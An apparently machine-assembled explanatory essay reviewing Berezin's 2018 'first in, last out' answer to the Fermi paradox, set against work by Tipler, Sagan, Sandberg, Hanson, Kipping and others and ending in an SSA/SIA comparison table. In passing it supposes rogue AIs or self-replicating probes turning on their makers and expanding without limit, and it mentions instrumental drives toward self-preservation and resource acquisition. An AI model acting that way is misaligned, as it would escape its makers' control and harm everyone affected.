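# Berezin's "first in, last out" solution to the Fermi paradox

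## The Fermi paradox and Berezin's 2018 paper

The "first in, last out" solution is a proposed answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity sees no sign of other civilizations in a universe that seems to have room for many. In *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Alexander Berezin (2018), a physicist at the National Research University of Electronic Technology in Russia, suggested that the first life to travel between the stars "necessarily eradicates all competition to fuel its own expansion", mostly without noticing what it destroys. Because nothing has eradicated humanity, Berezin concluded that humanity is first and will probably eradicate the others. The paper is only a few pages long, and Berezin ends it by hoping that he is wrong.

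The paradox goes back to 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where is everybody?" *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) defines it as a conflict between a high prior expectation of intelligent life elsewhere and the apparently lifeless universe we observe. The expectation is high partly because the Milky Way has some 300 billion stars, so even a small chance of a civilization at each one gives many civilizations. They would also have had time to spread. Most published estimates for settling the whole galaxy come to around ten million years, while life on Earth took 3.5 billion years to produce intelligence, so a civilization with a modest head start should have reached the Sun long ago.

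Any explanation that relies on how aliens behave has to hold for nearly all of them. As Sandberg and colleagues point out, if 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves, the surviving 1% would leave the puzzle largely unresolved. Much of the appeal of Berezin's idea is that it avoids this difficulty, since it requires only one civilization to expand.

In theory, the cheapest way to spread across the galaxy is with von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that copy themselves. They are named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied self-replicating machines. Each probe travels to a planetary system, mines it for material, and builds copies of itself, which it launches to other stars to do the same. The civilization that starts the process pays only for the first generation. Ellery (2022) estimates in *The prospect of von Neumann probes* that colonizing the galaxy would take 24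 generations and roughly a million years, for the cost of one or two probes. The probes would continue even if their builders died out.

Berezin defines life almost entirely by growth and reproduction. His argument applies equally to biological organisms, AIs that have rebelled against their makers and planet-sized minds like the one in Stanislaw Lem's novel *Solaris*. It requires only an expander, meaning a life form, civilization or machine population that keeps spreading from star to star, and the expander need not be intelligent.

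His last step uses the anthropic principle, which the physicist Brandon Carter formulated in 1974. According to this principle, the conditions needed for us to exist as observers restrict what we can observe. For example, no one could be observing from a planet that an expander had already taken apart for raw material. Berezin invokes the principle to explain why Earth and the Sun are still intact in a universe where the first expander destroys everyone else. He infers that humanity is the first, though this does not follow automatically.

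### Tipler, Sagan and Newman

Much of this argument was nearly forty years old in 2018. In *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, Tipler (1980) built on a 1975 paper by Michael Hart and used the same probes to argue that the galaxy is empty. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), Tipler held that self-replicating probes are so logical and economical that any advanced civilization would adopt them, and that they would explore or colonize the galaxy in under 300 million years. Since none are here, he concluded that no such civilization has ever existed in the galaxy. The argument depends on whether advanced civilizations would in fact build the probes.

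Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, gives a sense of how hard the argument bites once one grants that they would. Wiley estimates the number of probes that should have reached each star as

N_r = N_s × f_r × n_r × G_r

where N_s is the number of stellar societies that have ever arisen (colonies included), f_r the fraction of them that send out probes, n_r the number of missions each one launches, and G_r the fraction of the galaxy that a mission reaches. With 100,000 societies, one in ten of them sending a single mission, and each mission reaching 1% of the galaxy, 100 probes should be in the Solar System now. Wiley's upper values give 100 billion. He calls the result absurd, and means it to be.

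Carl Sagan and William Newman answered Tipler in 1983. Sagan's best-known line from the exchange, quoted in Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, is that "the absence of evidence is not the evidence of absence". They argued that if probes multiplied exponentially and unchecked, a single one could turn the entire mass of the galaxy into copies of itself within two million years. A species clever enough to build such a machine would see the danger to itself and hold back, so the galaxy could be full of prudent civilizations that have launched no probes. The two-million-year figure assumes a replication rate much higher than Tipler's, as Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) notes. Readers of *Physics Today* had already raised a similar worry in letters from March 1982, fearing that the machines would be ravenous and might turn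 on their makers. Science Frontiers, a digest of odd findings, summarized the letters.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) lists several replies that Sagan and Newman gave in addition to prudence. Aliens may have deliberately bypassed the Solar System because intelligence was evolving here. Some civilizations may have built machines that hunt von Neumann probes. Expansion may proceed by slow diffusion and leave large regions untouched. The second reply fits poorly with the appeal to prudence, since there would be little need for hunters unless some civilization had been imprudent enough to build such probes. Kipping also cites later modelling by Duncan Forgan, who found that predators generally do not reduce the probe population by much.

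Tipler had conceded the danger of mutated probes in the paper that Sagan and Newman were attacking. He argued that designers could build in restrictions so deep that a faulty copy would never work. Wiley supports this with a comparison from biology. Filling the galaxy takes about as many replications as there are stars, roughly 100 billion. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer, even though nobody designed their defences against it.

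The comparison is a decent reply to the fear of accidents, but it doesn't address a builder or an AI that wants unlimited growth. Wiley considers the deliberate release of a runaway probe and sets it aside because neither side of the debate had it in mind. Berezin's scenario is very close to this. He compares the situation to the tragedy of the commons, in which everyone has a reason to grab shared resources and a single bad actor can undo the restraint of the rest. One rogue AI could fill the entire supercluster with copies of itself, and Berezin sees no use in asking why it would. On this point his argument is stronger than Sagan and Newman's, which requires every civilization to show restraint. Kipping recalls that Jason Wright and colleagues coined the term "monocultural fallacy" for solutions that need every civilization to make the same choice.

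Berezin accepts the danger that Sagan and Newman described but does not share their confidence in good sense. His conclusion and premises are both close to Tipler's. Tipler's *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) assumes that intelligent life will inevitably leave its home planet and that the expansion, once begun, never stops. Berezin adds a forecast for humanity and an account of what happens to everyone who comes second.

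### Whether the silence needs a solution

Berezin, like Tipler, assumes that a silent galaxy is surprising. In June 2018, less than three months after his paper, Sandberg and colleagues argued that the silence is not surprising. Estimates of the number of civilizations usually come from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate of star formation, the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears, and the lifetime of a detectable civilization. People who use it tend to enter one best guess for each factor, which amounts to claiming that they know each factor exactly.

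A toy example shows how much this matters. Suppose nine unknown factors multiply to give the chance of a civilization at each star, and each could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting all nine to the midpoint, 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilizations, and the probability that it contains none is about 4 in 10^44. If we instead draw each factor at random from its whole range, the expected number of civilizations is still 100, but the galaxy is empty 21% of the time because a few low draws can make the product tiny.

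The most uncertain of the real factors is how easily life starts. Sandberg and colleagues represent it by a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude and a generous median of one origin of life per habitable planet. Before accounting for the fact that nobody has detected anything, they estimate a 52% chance that humanity is alone in the Milky Way and a 38% chance that it is alone in the observable universe. Accounting for it raises the chances to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe, depending on the kind of evidence used. The absence of any settlement raises the estimates far more than silence from nearby stars, which hardly changes them.

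The qualitative result does not depend on using a distribution fifty orders of magnitude wide, which a biologist with a firm theory of how life began could reasonably reject. When Sandberg and colleagues randomly recombined other researchers' published guesses for each factor, most of them optimistic, they still got a 30% chance of an empty galaxy and a 10% chance of an empty observable universe.

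This undercuts the opening of Berezin's paper, which calls the absence of visible aliens "highly unlikely" under commonplace assumptions and presents his solution as free of controversial ones. It also explains Wiley's absurd number. Wiley gets it by multiplication, starting from 100,000 societies because published estimates of the number of civilizations hardly ever fall below 10,000. If there is around a 50% chance that no one else is in the galaxy, humanity may well be first in Berezin's sense, with no competitors there to eradicate.

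### Two versions and their readers

Berezin posted the paper twice within a week. The version of 20 March cites four works, none from the literature on the Fermi paradox: a newspaper article by Richard Dawkins, *Solaris*, an article in *Science* on what defines life, and a book by Isaac Asimov. Near the end, Berezin asks what humanity can do to prevent the outcome and answers, "Most likely, nothing."

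In the version of 27 March he dropped that answer. He brought in Tipler, Sagan and Newman, and added a passage on social forces, with free market capitalism as an example. He also lengthened his best-known comparison. In the first version an expander wipes out other life the way a construction crew demolishes an anthill. In the second the crew does it "because they lack incentive to protect it", which moves the fault from not noticing to not caring. The new reference to Tipler has the wrong year, 1981, and a word missing from the title. Centauri Dreams had printed the same slip in 2012, so Berezin may have met the exchange at second hand. (An article that Tipler (1981), in *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, wrote for *Physics Today* under the same title probably helped to confuse the dates.)

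The press began covering the paper at the end of May. *Cosmos* and IFLScience published articles within a day or so of each other, and Live Science, ScienceAlert and Big Think also covered it. Two years later, The Next Web (2020) still described it as a new spin on the paradox. Most of these writers explained the central twist correctly. ScienceAlert wrote that humans are probably "not the ants, but the future destroyers", which is also what Berezin means when he predicts a future "even worse than extinction". The only future he predicts for humanity is one in which it survives and kills everyone else, and he takes it for granted that this would be worse than dying out.

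Other readers misread Berezin in opposite ways. Live Science's headline, *Aliens Are Real, But Humans Will Probably Kill Them All*, credits him with discovering that aliens exist, which he never claimed. His hypothesis concerns what an expanding civilization would do to any competitors that exist, and he recommends searching for alien life as the only way to find out whether he is wrong. The SETI Institute's *Where is everybody?*, an essay first published by NBC News, takes him to mean that an ancient alien empire already occupies the galaxy, and asks why we find no trace of it when anyone living under Rome could see Roman architecture everywhere. That would be a good objection if Berezin had proposed such an empire, but his account rules one out because humanity would not have survived it.

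A subtler mistake concerns the passage Berezin added in the second version, about "forces far stronger than the free will of individuals". He means that these forces drive the expansion, so well-meaning individuals cannot halt it. His own example, free market capitalism, confirms this, since it makes sense as a cause of growth that no one person controls and very little sense as a way to stop it. Live Science instead reported that stopping humanity would take such forces, and that they might be hard to muster. *Cosmos* made the same error, judging by the excerpt that C C (2018) posted to a science forum in *Physicist answers the Fermi Paradox*. Carpineti (2018), in the IFLScience article *A Physicist Claims He's Figured Out Why We Haven't Met Aliens Yet*, reads the passage correctly and adds colonialism as another example.

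Berezin's paper does not seem to have appeared in a journal, and academic discussion of it is hard to find. Kipping, whose introduction reviews the argument over self-replicating probes from the 1960s onward, does not name him. In 2022, Ellery described the older debate between Sagan and Tipler as "almost forgotten today", which may be why so many reporters thought Berezin's answer was new.

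## Why the first expanding civilization would erase the others

Berezin's eradication premise is that the first expander necessarily destroys all competition as it grows. He builds up to it by defining life by growth, then arguing that growing life fills a galaxy quickly and that expanders are about as likely to meet as they are to exist.

### Life as growth

Berezin starts from an article in *Science* that lists seven traits of living things: homeostasis (the upkeep of stable internal conditions), organization, metabolism, growth, adaptation, responsiveness and reproduction. To make the definition hold whatever life is made of, he drops homeostasis and organization, and assumes that any evolved system will have metabolism, adaptation and responsiveness. That leaves growth and reproduction, which he regards as nearly the same thing. They give life a reason to leave its original habitat and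 eventually its planet.

Berezin excludes civilizations that stay at home from his argument. He grants that such a civilization is alive and deserves moral treatment, but calls it irrelevant to the paradox because it has stopped growing and nobody could detect it. This restriction is fair, but he then concludes that we should "expect all life in this context to have strong incentives for growth". His definition selects expanding civilizations without establishing how common they are, or whether any exist.

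Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, had already questioned the assumption of exponential growth. The first two sentences of Berezin's abstract match theirs word for word, although he does not cite them. Haqq-Misra and Baum argue that people expect aliens to expand exponentially because humans have done so. But exponential growth in human populations has often, perhaps always, been unsustainable, and some populations, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, never grew that way. If aliens face similar limits, the galaxy may hold slow-growing civilizations that have not had time to reach Earth, and the remains of fast-growing ones that collapsed.

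Berezin agrees that exponential growth cannot last. He cites Isaac Asimov's calculation that if humanity kept reproducing at the rate of Asimov's day, it would have to fill the observable universe within 4,200 years. No civilization could keep growing exponentially, because even if it expanded at the speed of light, the volume it occupied would grow only as the cube of the elapsed time.

However, the sustainability argument is weak against an expander that only needs its colonies to keep founding new ones. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, point out that colonies with no population growth would still fill the galaxy if each launched one ship every 10,000 years, for whatever reason. A collapse in one system would not bring down the others, since they would be too far apart to share an economy. Wiley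 adds that on Earth the fast expanders won, and did not burn out before colonizing much of the planet.

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), on which Haqq-Misra also worked, treats growth in energy use and growth in territory as separate questions. In eight of its ten scenarios for humanity in a thousand years, people can use resources beyond Earth, but in only one do they use more energy than the sunlight reaching Earth could supply. The paper also cites an estimate by Balbi and Lingam that waste heat would make Earth uninhabitable in about 1,000 years if energy use grew by 1% a year. A civilization might expand into space to get rid of that heat. So some life may well keep spreading, and Berezin's argument needs only one such case, but his definition does not guarantee it.

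### How fast expanders spread and how often they meet

Berezin estimates that filling the galaxy would take at least 100,000 years, and filling the supercluster (the much larger group of galaxies that includes ours) at least 500 million. Both figures assume travel at close to the speed of light. The first is tiny compared with the 3.5 billion years that intelligence took to evolve on Earth, though he concedes that the second is "considerably more".

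For the galaxy, the conclusion holds even if travel is much slower. Wright and colleagues assume ships that fly at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, about as fast as today's interplanetary probes, have a range of 33 light years, and never improve. Settlement still fills the galaxy in 100 million to a billion years, because stars drift past one another and carry their colonists to new neighbours. Newman and Sagan had found that slow-growing civilizations might need ten billion years, but their model treated the stars as fixed.

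The faster the first civilization expands, the less chance a second has to claim territory. If settling a galaxy takes 100 million years, the galaxy is partly settled for only about 1% of its history, so a rival that arises at a random time will probably miss the period when it could still claim a share. For the supercluster, the figure is at least 5%, so rivals are more likely there.

Berezin then introduces two parameters. Parameter A is the probability that life becomes detectable within a certain range of Earth. Our observations put it at zero or very close to zero, depending on whether we count ourselves. Parameter B is the probability that several expanders that arose independently meet while expanding. He holds that nearly identical processes determine both parameters, so they have a similar order of magnitude, "barring the existence of late-stage Great filters".

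That exception is itself an assumption. A late Great Filter would stop civilizations after they became detectable but before they expanded, so A could be large and B tiny. Berezin begins by criticizing other solutions for relying on Great Filters, but ruling out a late one is a guess about the same unknown. In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) instead combine the silence with optimistic assumptions about how often intelligence arises. They derive an upper bound of 5,000 years on how long technological civilizations last, which they don't present as a forecast. A civilization with that lifespan would be gone long before it could cross the galaxy, even at the speed of light.

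Without any filter, the claim still depends on what B means. Suppose expanders arise independently and a region contains 0.01 of them on average. The number in the region then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for rare independent events:

P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.00995

P(at least two) = 1 − 1.01 × e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.00005

A region is about 200 times less likely to contain two expanders than one. The gap widens as expanders become rarer, because the chance of one shrinks in proportion to the expected number of expanders, while the chance of two shrinks in proportion to the square of that number. If B is the chance that a region contains two expanders that could meet, Berezin's claim is wrong.

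It is right if B is the chance that a given expander has a neighbour. One expander's existence does not change the odds for anyone else, so the expected number of others is still 0.01 and the chance of at least one is again 0.00995. Berezin probably needs this reading, since A also describes what one civilization, ours, finds around it. But if A is close to zero then so is B, which means that hardly any expander will ever meet a competitor and rarity alone would explain the silence. For eradication to matter, competitors must be common enough to meet, and then the near-zero value of A needs another explanation, which Berezin finds in the anthropic principle.

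### Indifference, careless probes and the commons

Berezin expects the first expanding civilization to eradicate others through indifference rather than malice, as a construction crew destroys an anthill. Even if the civilization's members tried to be careful, their self-replicating (von Neumann) probes probably would not be. He also invokes the tragedy of the commons, arguing that nobody could prevent a bad actor from appearing at interstellar scale.

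Berezin's anthill comparison does not by itself show that the first expanding civilization would erase all the others. A construction crew destroys the ants on its building site but not those in the next field. Indifference leads to extinction only if the expanding civilization wants all the land. Berezin needs his argument from the commons to establish that, but he gives it only one short paragraph. The economist Robin Hanson had worked out a much fuller version twenty years earlier.

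Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagines colonists who travel between "oases" such as stars. A ship lands, the colony grows for a while, and then it launches ships of its own. Nobody can enforce property rights over an unclaimed oasis, so it goes to whoever arrives first. In simplified notation, the number of ships from one colony that survive the trip is

G = R / (C × M)

where R is the resources available for launching, C the cost of one ship, and M the number of ships that must set out for one to survive. Suppose G is greater than 1 at the frontier. Colonists there could then leave a little sooner or fly a little farther, pull ahead of the others, and still replace themselves. Eventually some will, and their descendants become the new frontier. The process settles down only when the frontier moves at the highest speed at which G is still 1. All the growth at each frontier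 oasis then goes into replacing ships lost on the way. Colonists who prefer to conserve an oasis fall behind, so nobody has to want the result for it to happen.

Hanson's model gives Berezin a mechanism, but it does not show that the first expander would remove "all competition". Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Frontier colonists take only what supports rapid growth, and the loss of some ships in flight limits the share of oases they occupy. They miss a few oases, and Hanson suggests that the Solar System might be one. He admits that a slower second wave could use what the first left behind, but a wave moving at less than 79% of the first one's speed would have covered less than half the volume, since 0.79 cubed is 0.49. In this model an expander could have passed us by long ago, in which case humanity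 would not be first.

The burning also requires many generations of colonists, so that selection has time to act. *Space races* contrasts this with long-range colonization, which takes few generations and limited resources, and asks whether even very aggressive expanders would leave much unused. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

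### Could a careful civilization come first?

A careful first expander might spare inhabited systems, or station machines there to keep later arrivals out. If it could do either reliably, Berezin's claim that the first expander necessarily erases the others would be false.

Distance makes both difficult. Wright and colleagues argue that a shared culture depends on communication and ultimately on the possibility of coercion, so colonies will diverge if light takes more than a lifetime to travel between them. Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, tested a related idea by scattering simulated civilizations across a ring of the galaxy. He counted a later civilization as part of an earlier one's group if a signal could reach its home planet before it emerged. With 500 civilizations, a single group formed only if they lasted more than about 250,000 years on average, and it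 formed more easily when they arose close together in time. One ancient, long-lived civilization was not enough to unite the galaxy. Because Forgan's civilizations only send signals, his result is more relevant to shared norms than to an expander with probes at every star.

Chasing offenders also takes a lot of resources. Replying to a proposal for policing the frontier in a March 1998 mailing-list message, Hanson argued that the wave already moves as fast as it can without property rights, so the resources needed to catch anyone who slips ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

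There would also be many potential offenders. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that a galaxy-ending catastrophe becomes almost inevitable once there are many independent actors, unless governance is extremely effective. If each of 100 billion settled systems had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a reckless expander, we should expect about 100 of them.

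A claim about what the first expander *necessarily* does may also look like the monocultural fallacy. Michael Hart made the underlying objection in 1975, against explanations such as a lack of interest in space travel. Whatever kept the inhabitants of Vega at home in 600,000 BC might not have kept them there a thousand years later, and would not explain why nobody came from Sirius. Lane's *Self-Preservation and Information* offers a possible defence, which is that intelligent agents share the instrumental goals of self-preservation and acquiring resources, whatever their ultimate goals. But an agent could want resources without taking all of them.

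Berezin's argument that one bad actor is enough is a better defence, and it applies within a single expanding civilization as well as between several. Hart's objection is therefore a bigger problem for the idea of a careful expander, whose colonies and probes must all show restraint, than for the idea of a careless one.

Still, this makes eradication likely at best. The argument assumes that colonies change independently. Probes that share the deeply built-in restrictions Tipler imagined could follow one policy without exchanging messages. The expected figure of 100 reckless systems would then be a poor guide, because the systems would tend to fail together or not at all. A guard also has to win only at the system it protects, where it may have had millions of years to prepare.

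### Berserkers and the dark forest

Two better-known answers to the paradox also involve aliens that kill. The berserker hypothesis takes its name from Fred Saberhagen's novels about machines that hunt down life. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes it as a civilization's strategy of sending probes to neutralize potentially hostile civilizations before they become a threat. The dark forest hypothesis, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, holds that civilizations hide because any that reveals itself risks a pre-emptive attack.

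In both cases the killing is deliberate, but Berezin's expander need not have any opinion about its victims. Hiding from it would not help, because it would take the planet whether or not anyone lived there.

The three proposals also differ about what is out there now. In a dark forest, many civilizations may be living quietly nearby. If berserkers exist, they have emptied the galaxy but have not yet reached us. Wright and colleagues object that berserkers able to keep up with the most advanced colonies would amount to a galaxy-spanning civilization, so we would still have to explain why we see no sign of one. Berezin avoids this problem by placing the destruction in the future and proposing that humanity will probably cause it.

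Berezin's argument also doesn't depend on the dark forest's case for striking first, which *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) shows to be fragile. In Dam's example, a civilization has found a neighbour that it knows will attack. Over three time steps, with nobody else involved, striking gives an expected survival of 2.63 steps and doing nothing gives 1.91. But unseen third parties might punish a striker or help a civilization that holds back. Striking is guaranteed to remain the better choice only if the probability that such a party acts is at most 0.445. This threshold falls to 0.039 when the civilization looks two hundred steps ahead.

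### Berezin's 2019 paper

A year later, Berezin (2019) proposed a different solution in *Solving the Fermi paradox without assumptions*. It does not rely on the anthropic principle and places an internal limit on the growth of any civilization.

Berezin describes "agents" that act to maximize their future freedom of action. Every action uses fuel, so an agent keeps the most options open by hoarding as much matter as it can. In his model, agents put everything they own into reaching more resources in space, and after t rounds each one's wealth is proportional to its starting wealth raised to the power t. An agent that starts with 1% less wealth than the leader therefore has 0.99^t times the leader's wealth after t rounds, or about 0.004% of it after 1,000 rounds. The leader, which he calls the alpha-agent, ends up with almost everything.

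Agents can also steal from one another. The effort of guarding a store grows with its surface area, while its capacity grows with its volume, so one big sphere takes the least effort to guard. If the agents keep adding to it, it eventually collapses into a black hole. Some individuals may escape, but the wealth is lost and the survivors have to start over. Berezin thinks von Neumann probes face the same fate, because they too gain by gathering as much material as possible before each flight.

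The argument that hoarding leads to collapse is weak. Two equal spheres hold as much as one large sphere and have only 26% more surface to guard, which seems a small drawback for an agent that values its future options. Berezin replies that no agent is in control, because anyone who pauses for safety will lose to someone else. Yet he also argues that the alpha-agent eventually owns nearly everything and that no revolt against it can succeed. Such an agent has little to fear from thieves and could spread out its store.

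The 2019 paper also conflicts with the 2018 one. In the 2018 paper, nothing stops the first expanding civilization from filling the supercluster, but in the 2019 paper, any technology that lets a civilization leave a noticeable mark on a stellar scale inevitably leads to that civilization's ruin. This is a late Great Filter, which the 2018 argument explicitly set aside. Berezin leaves open whether a civilization made up of a single agent would meet the same fate, so a lone AI might escape it.

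He also suggests ways for other civilizations to avoid collapse. The poorer agents could revolt while they still outweigh the leader, or a war with another civilization could force constant spending. A few civilizations might also overcome their own incentives to grow and forcibly restrain younger ones for their own safety. In 2018 he had written that there was "no possibility" of preventing bad actors from appearing at interstellar scale.

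## Does our existence show that humanity is first?

Berezin gives the inference from survival only a few lines. In full, the reasoning is that an earlier expanding civilization would have destroyed us, so because we exist, we must be first. "Rare Earth" solutions explain why humans are first by supposing that planets like ours are extremely uncommon. Berezin thinks his solution is better because it reaches the same conclusion by "the anthropic principle alone".

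Even if an expander destroys everything it reaches, our existence shows only that none has reached us. Suppose a hundred civilizations, scattered across many galaxies, get to our level before any expander reaches them. Each could use Berezin's argument to conclude that it is first, but at most one would be right. The anthropic principle explains why all hundred find their planets intact, but none of them can use it to work out which civilization started first.

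### Three ways to find Earth untouched

An untouched Earth is consistent with three situations. Civilizations may never expand, because interstellar travel is too hard or because they collapse or stay at home. Humanity may be the first in its region to get this far. Or another civilization may have started expanding but not yet reached Earth. Berezin's "last out" follows only if humanity is first and goes on to expand. If no civilization expands, humanity won't either, and if another civilization is already expanding toward Earth, it will incidentally destroy humanity in Berezin's argument.

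Big Think objected that Berezin had missed the possibility that nobody else has developed interstellar travel yet. This hardly counts against him, since that is more or less what being first means. But humanity has not developed interstellar travel either. If nobody has, another civilization could still do so before us, and Berezin's statement that we are "the first to arrive at the stage" is premature.

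Some readers concluded instead that humanity is either first or doomed. Carpineti asked whether we need to "either go out there and conquer or be destroyed". Berezin does not state that alternative. He infers from our survival that we are first, without considering that another civilisation may be expanding but not have reached us yet. ScienceAlert did consider this, asking whether we might be ants that nobody has demolished yet, and answered no on his behalf. That is a correct reading of Berezin, but his premises don't rule the possibility out. The "first or doomed" conclusion is closer to what those premises support, though it leaves out the possibility that nobody expands.

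Within the Milky Way, an approaching front is unlikely if expanders are rare. If one arises in the galaxy every billion years on average, and its front takes ten million years to cross, the chance that a front is crossing now is about 1%. If one arises every million years, a front is almost certainly coming. One objection is that at such a rate, something would have wiped us out long ago.

### Survival and the empty sky

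That reply overlooks a selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain observers. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, considered catastrophes that reach a planet from outside, including annihilation by a hostile race of space-colonizing robots. However often these happen, observers will always find that their own planet has survived so far. Even if something sterilized the typical cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years, the few survivors would see a long history without such a catastrophe. On this reasoning, our survival cannot show that expanders are rare.

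To avoid this bias, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They argued that if catastrophes were frequent, most civilizations would live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less than about once every billion years.

In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent (2005) replied that this does not follow. If every planet faces the same constant risk once it exists, its chance of lasting 4.5 billion years is the same whenever it formed, so Earth's late date is not evidence about the risk. The bound would hold only for catastrophes that also stop planets from forming afterwards. Kent thought this implausible for the robots, which would presumably rather colonize finished planets than wait for new ones. Berezin's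 expander may be an exception. If it turned every solar system into a supercomputer and stayed, it would leave little material for a later Earth. Earth's late date would then give the bound some support, provided the date is typical among inhabited planets.

The empty sky is a separate fact, and selection explains it less easily. We can see a front coming if its light arrives well before it does. For a front that starts at distance D and moves at speed v, where c is the speed of light,

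warning time = D/v − D/c

If the front starts at a distance D of one billion light years, and we ignore the expansion of space, its target gets 1 billion years of warning at 0.5c, 111 million years at 0.9c and 10 million years at 0.99c. The target can see the front for a fraction 1 − v/c of its journey, which is half at 0.5c but only 1% at 0.99c. In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that if fronts move very fast, a search for aliens could succeed only in the brief interval between the arrival of the first light and the arrival of the front, so it is no surprise that we are not in that interval now.

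Slow fronts, by contrast, should be visible before they reach us. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, simulated civilizations that expand and visibly change the space they occupy. From the places where new civilizations arose, the occupied regions that were visible at all usually looked much larger than the full Moon. They found that our empty sky is strong evidence against expansion speeds below about a third of the speed of light. This assumes that an occupied region looks different from an untouched one. One search for such a difference, a survey of 100,000 galaxies, found none in which a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*.

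How much warning we would get of an expanding civilization depends on its distance as well as its speed. A front that starts 50,000 light years away and moves at 0.1c gives only 450,000 years of warning, so the silence of our own galaxy does not require near-light speeds. Other galaxies are the problem for Berezin, because if the first expander in each region eventually takes it over, our being first explains only the silence of our own region, and we can see much farther than that. Many distant galaxies should already look occupied, unless expanders are rare everywhere or their fronts travel almost as fast as light.

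### Kipping's model of a filling universe

Kipping quantified the same reasoning in 2026. He modeled "expanders", meaning anything that spreads between galaxies and leaves them unable to produce observers like us. The model has three parameters: the spawn rate λ, which is the average number of expanders a galaxy produces per billion years; the front speed, at which all expanders spread; and the start time, which is the earliest date an expander can appear. A galaxy fills up when it produces an expander or when a front from elsewhere reaches it.

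The filled fraction f, the share of galaxies that expanders have taken over by now, is

f = 1 − exp(−kλ)

where k depends on the front speed, the start time and the expansion of the universe. The product kλ is the average number of expanders that started early enough and close enough to have reached a given galaxy by today. If expanders arise independently, the chance that there were none is exp(−kλ), and the galaxy is then still empty.

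Kipping uses two start times, both of which allow the 4.5 billion years that Earth took to produce us. The cautious one, 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, counts from the formation of the oldest well-dated rocky planets, which orbit Kepler-444, a star about 11 billion years old. The other, which he considers more realistic, is 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and assumes that rocky planets could form almost from the beginning.

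With the later start and fronts moving at 0.1c, half the universe is full by now if one galaxy in 240,000 has ever produced an expander. With the earlier start, one in a million is enough at 0.1c, and one in a billion near the speed of light. This thousandfold drop occurs because a front moving ten times as fast covers a thousand times the volume in the same time, so k grows about a thousandfold and λ can be that much smaller.

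The universe also goes from half full to nearly full over a fairly narrow range of spawn rates. For f to be 50%, kλ must be about 0.69, and for f to be 99.9%, it must be about ten times that, or 6.9.

According to Williams (2026), in *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life*, Kipping had expected cosmic expansion to isolate most galaxies from one another. He was surprised that civilizations spreading at only 0.1c could fill the universe. This takes many civilizations starting in scattered places, since no single one can fill the universe at that speed.

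In an email to Williams, Kipping summed up the conflict between a full universe and our experience as "we exist, so this scenario seems incompatible". This is Berezin's inference on a larger scale, and Kipping's paper treats it more carefully. Even if expanders have filled 99.9% of the universe, a large enough universe still contains empty pockets, and observers like us could arise only there. Whether our existence counts against a nearly full universe depends on how we reason from the fact that we exist.

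### Two ways of counting observers

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), we reason as if we were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist, or from a chosen group of them called the reference class. Under the competing Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), we give more weight to hypotheses with more observers like us, in proportion to their number.

To see how SSA and SIA differ, suppose a fair coin toss creates one person on heads and a hundred on tails, and all you know is that you exist. Under SSA, the probability of tails stays at 50%, because somebody would have existed either way. Under SIA, tails becomes a hundred times as likely as heads, which raises its probability to about 99%.

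Under SSA, our existence provides almost no evidence about f in Kipping's model. If the reference class contains only civilizations like ours, all of them live in unfilled galaxies, whether those galaxies make up 99.9% of the universe or 0.1%. Our survival then doesn't support Berezin's conclusion, and it gives us no reason to change our prior beliefs about how common expanders are.

The choice of reference class can change this. Aaronson points out that the regions behind the fronts may eventually hold trillions of times more conscious experience than the regions outside. If the reference class includes their inhabitants, our position outside would be very unusual in a universe that fills up, and under SSA it would be evidence against such a universe. Hanson, in Aaronson's account, takes it as given that our experience is human and leaves the question open.

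With SIA, our existence does count. Kipping assumes that civilizations like ours arise in proportion to λ, since whatever makes expanders common should make their ancestors common too. But they can arise only in the unfilled fraction, exp(−kλ). The weight on each spawn rate is therefore proportional to

λ × exp(−kλ)

It is small when λ is tiny, because very few civilizations arise, and when λ is large, because very little room remains. It peaks at kλ = 1, where f is about 0.63.

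| kλ | Filled fraction f | Relative weight under SSA (civilizations like ours only) | Relative weight under SIA (peak = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.41 |

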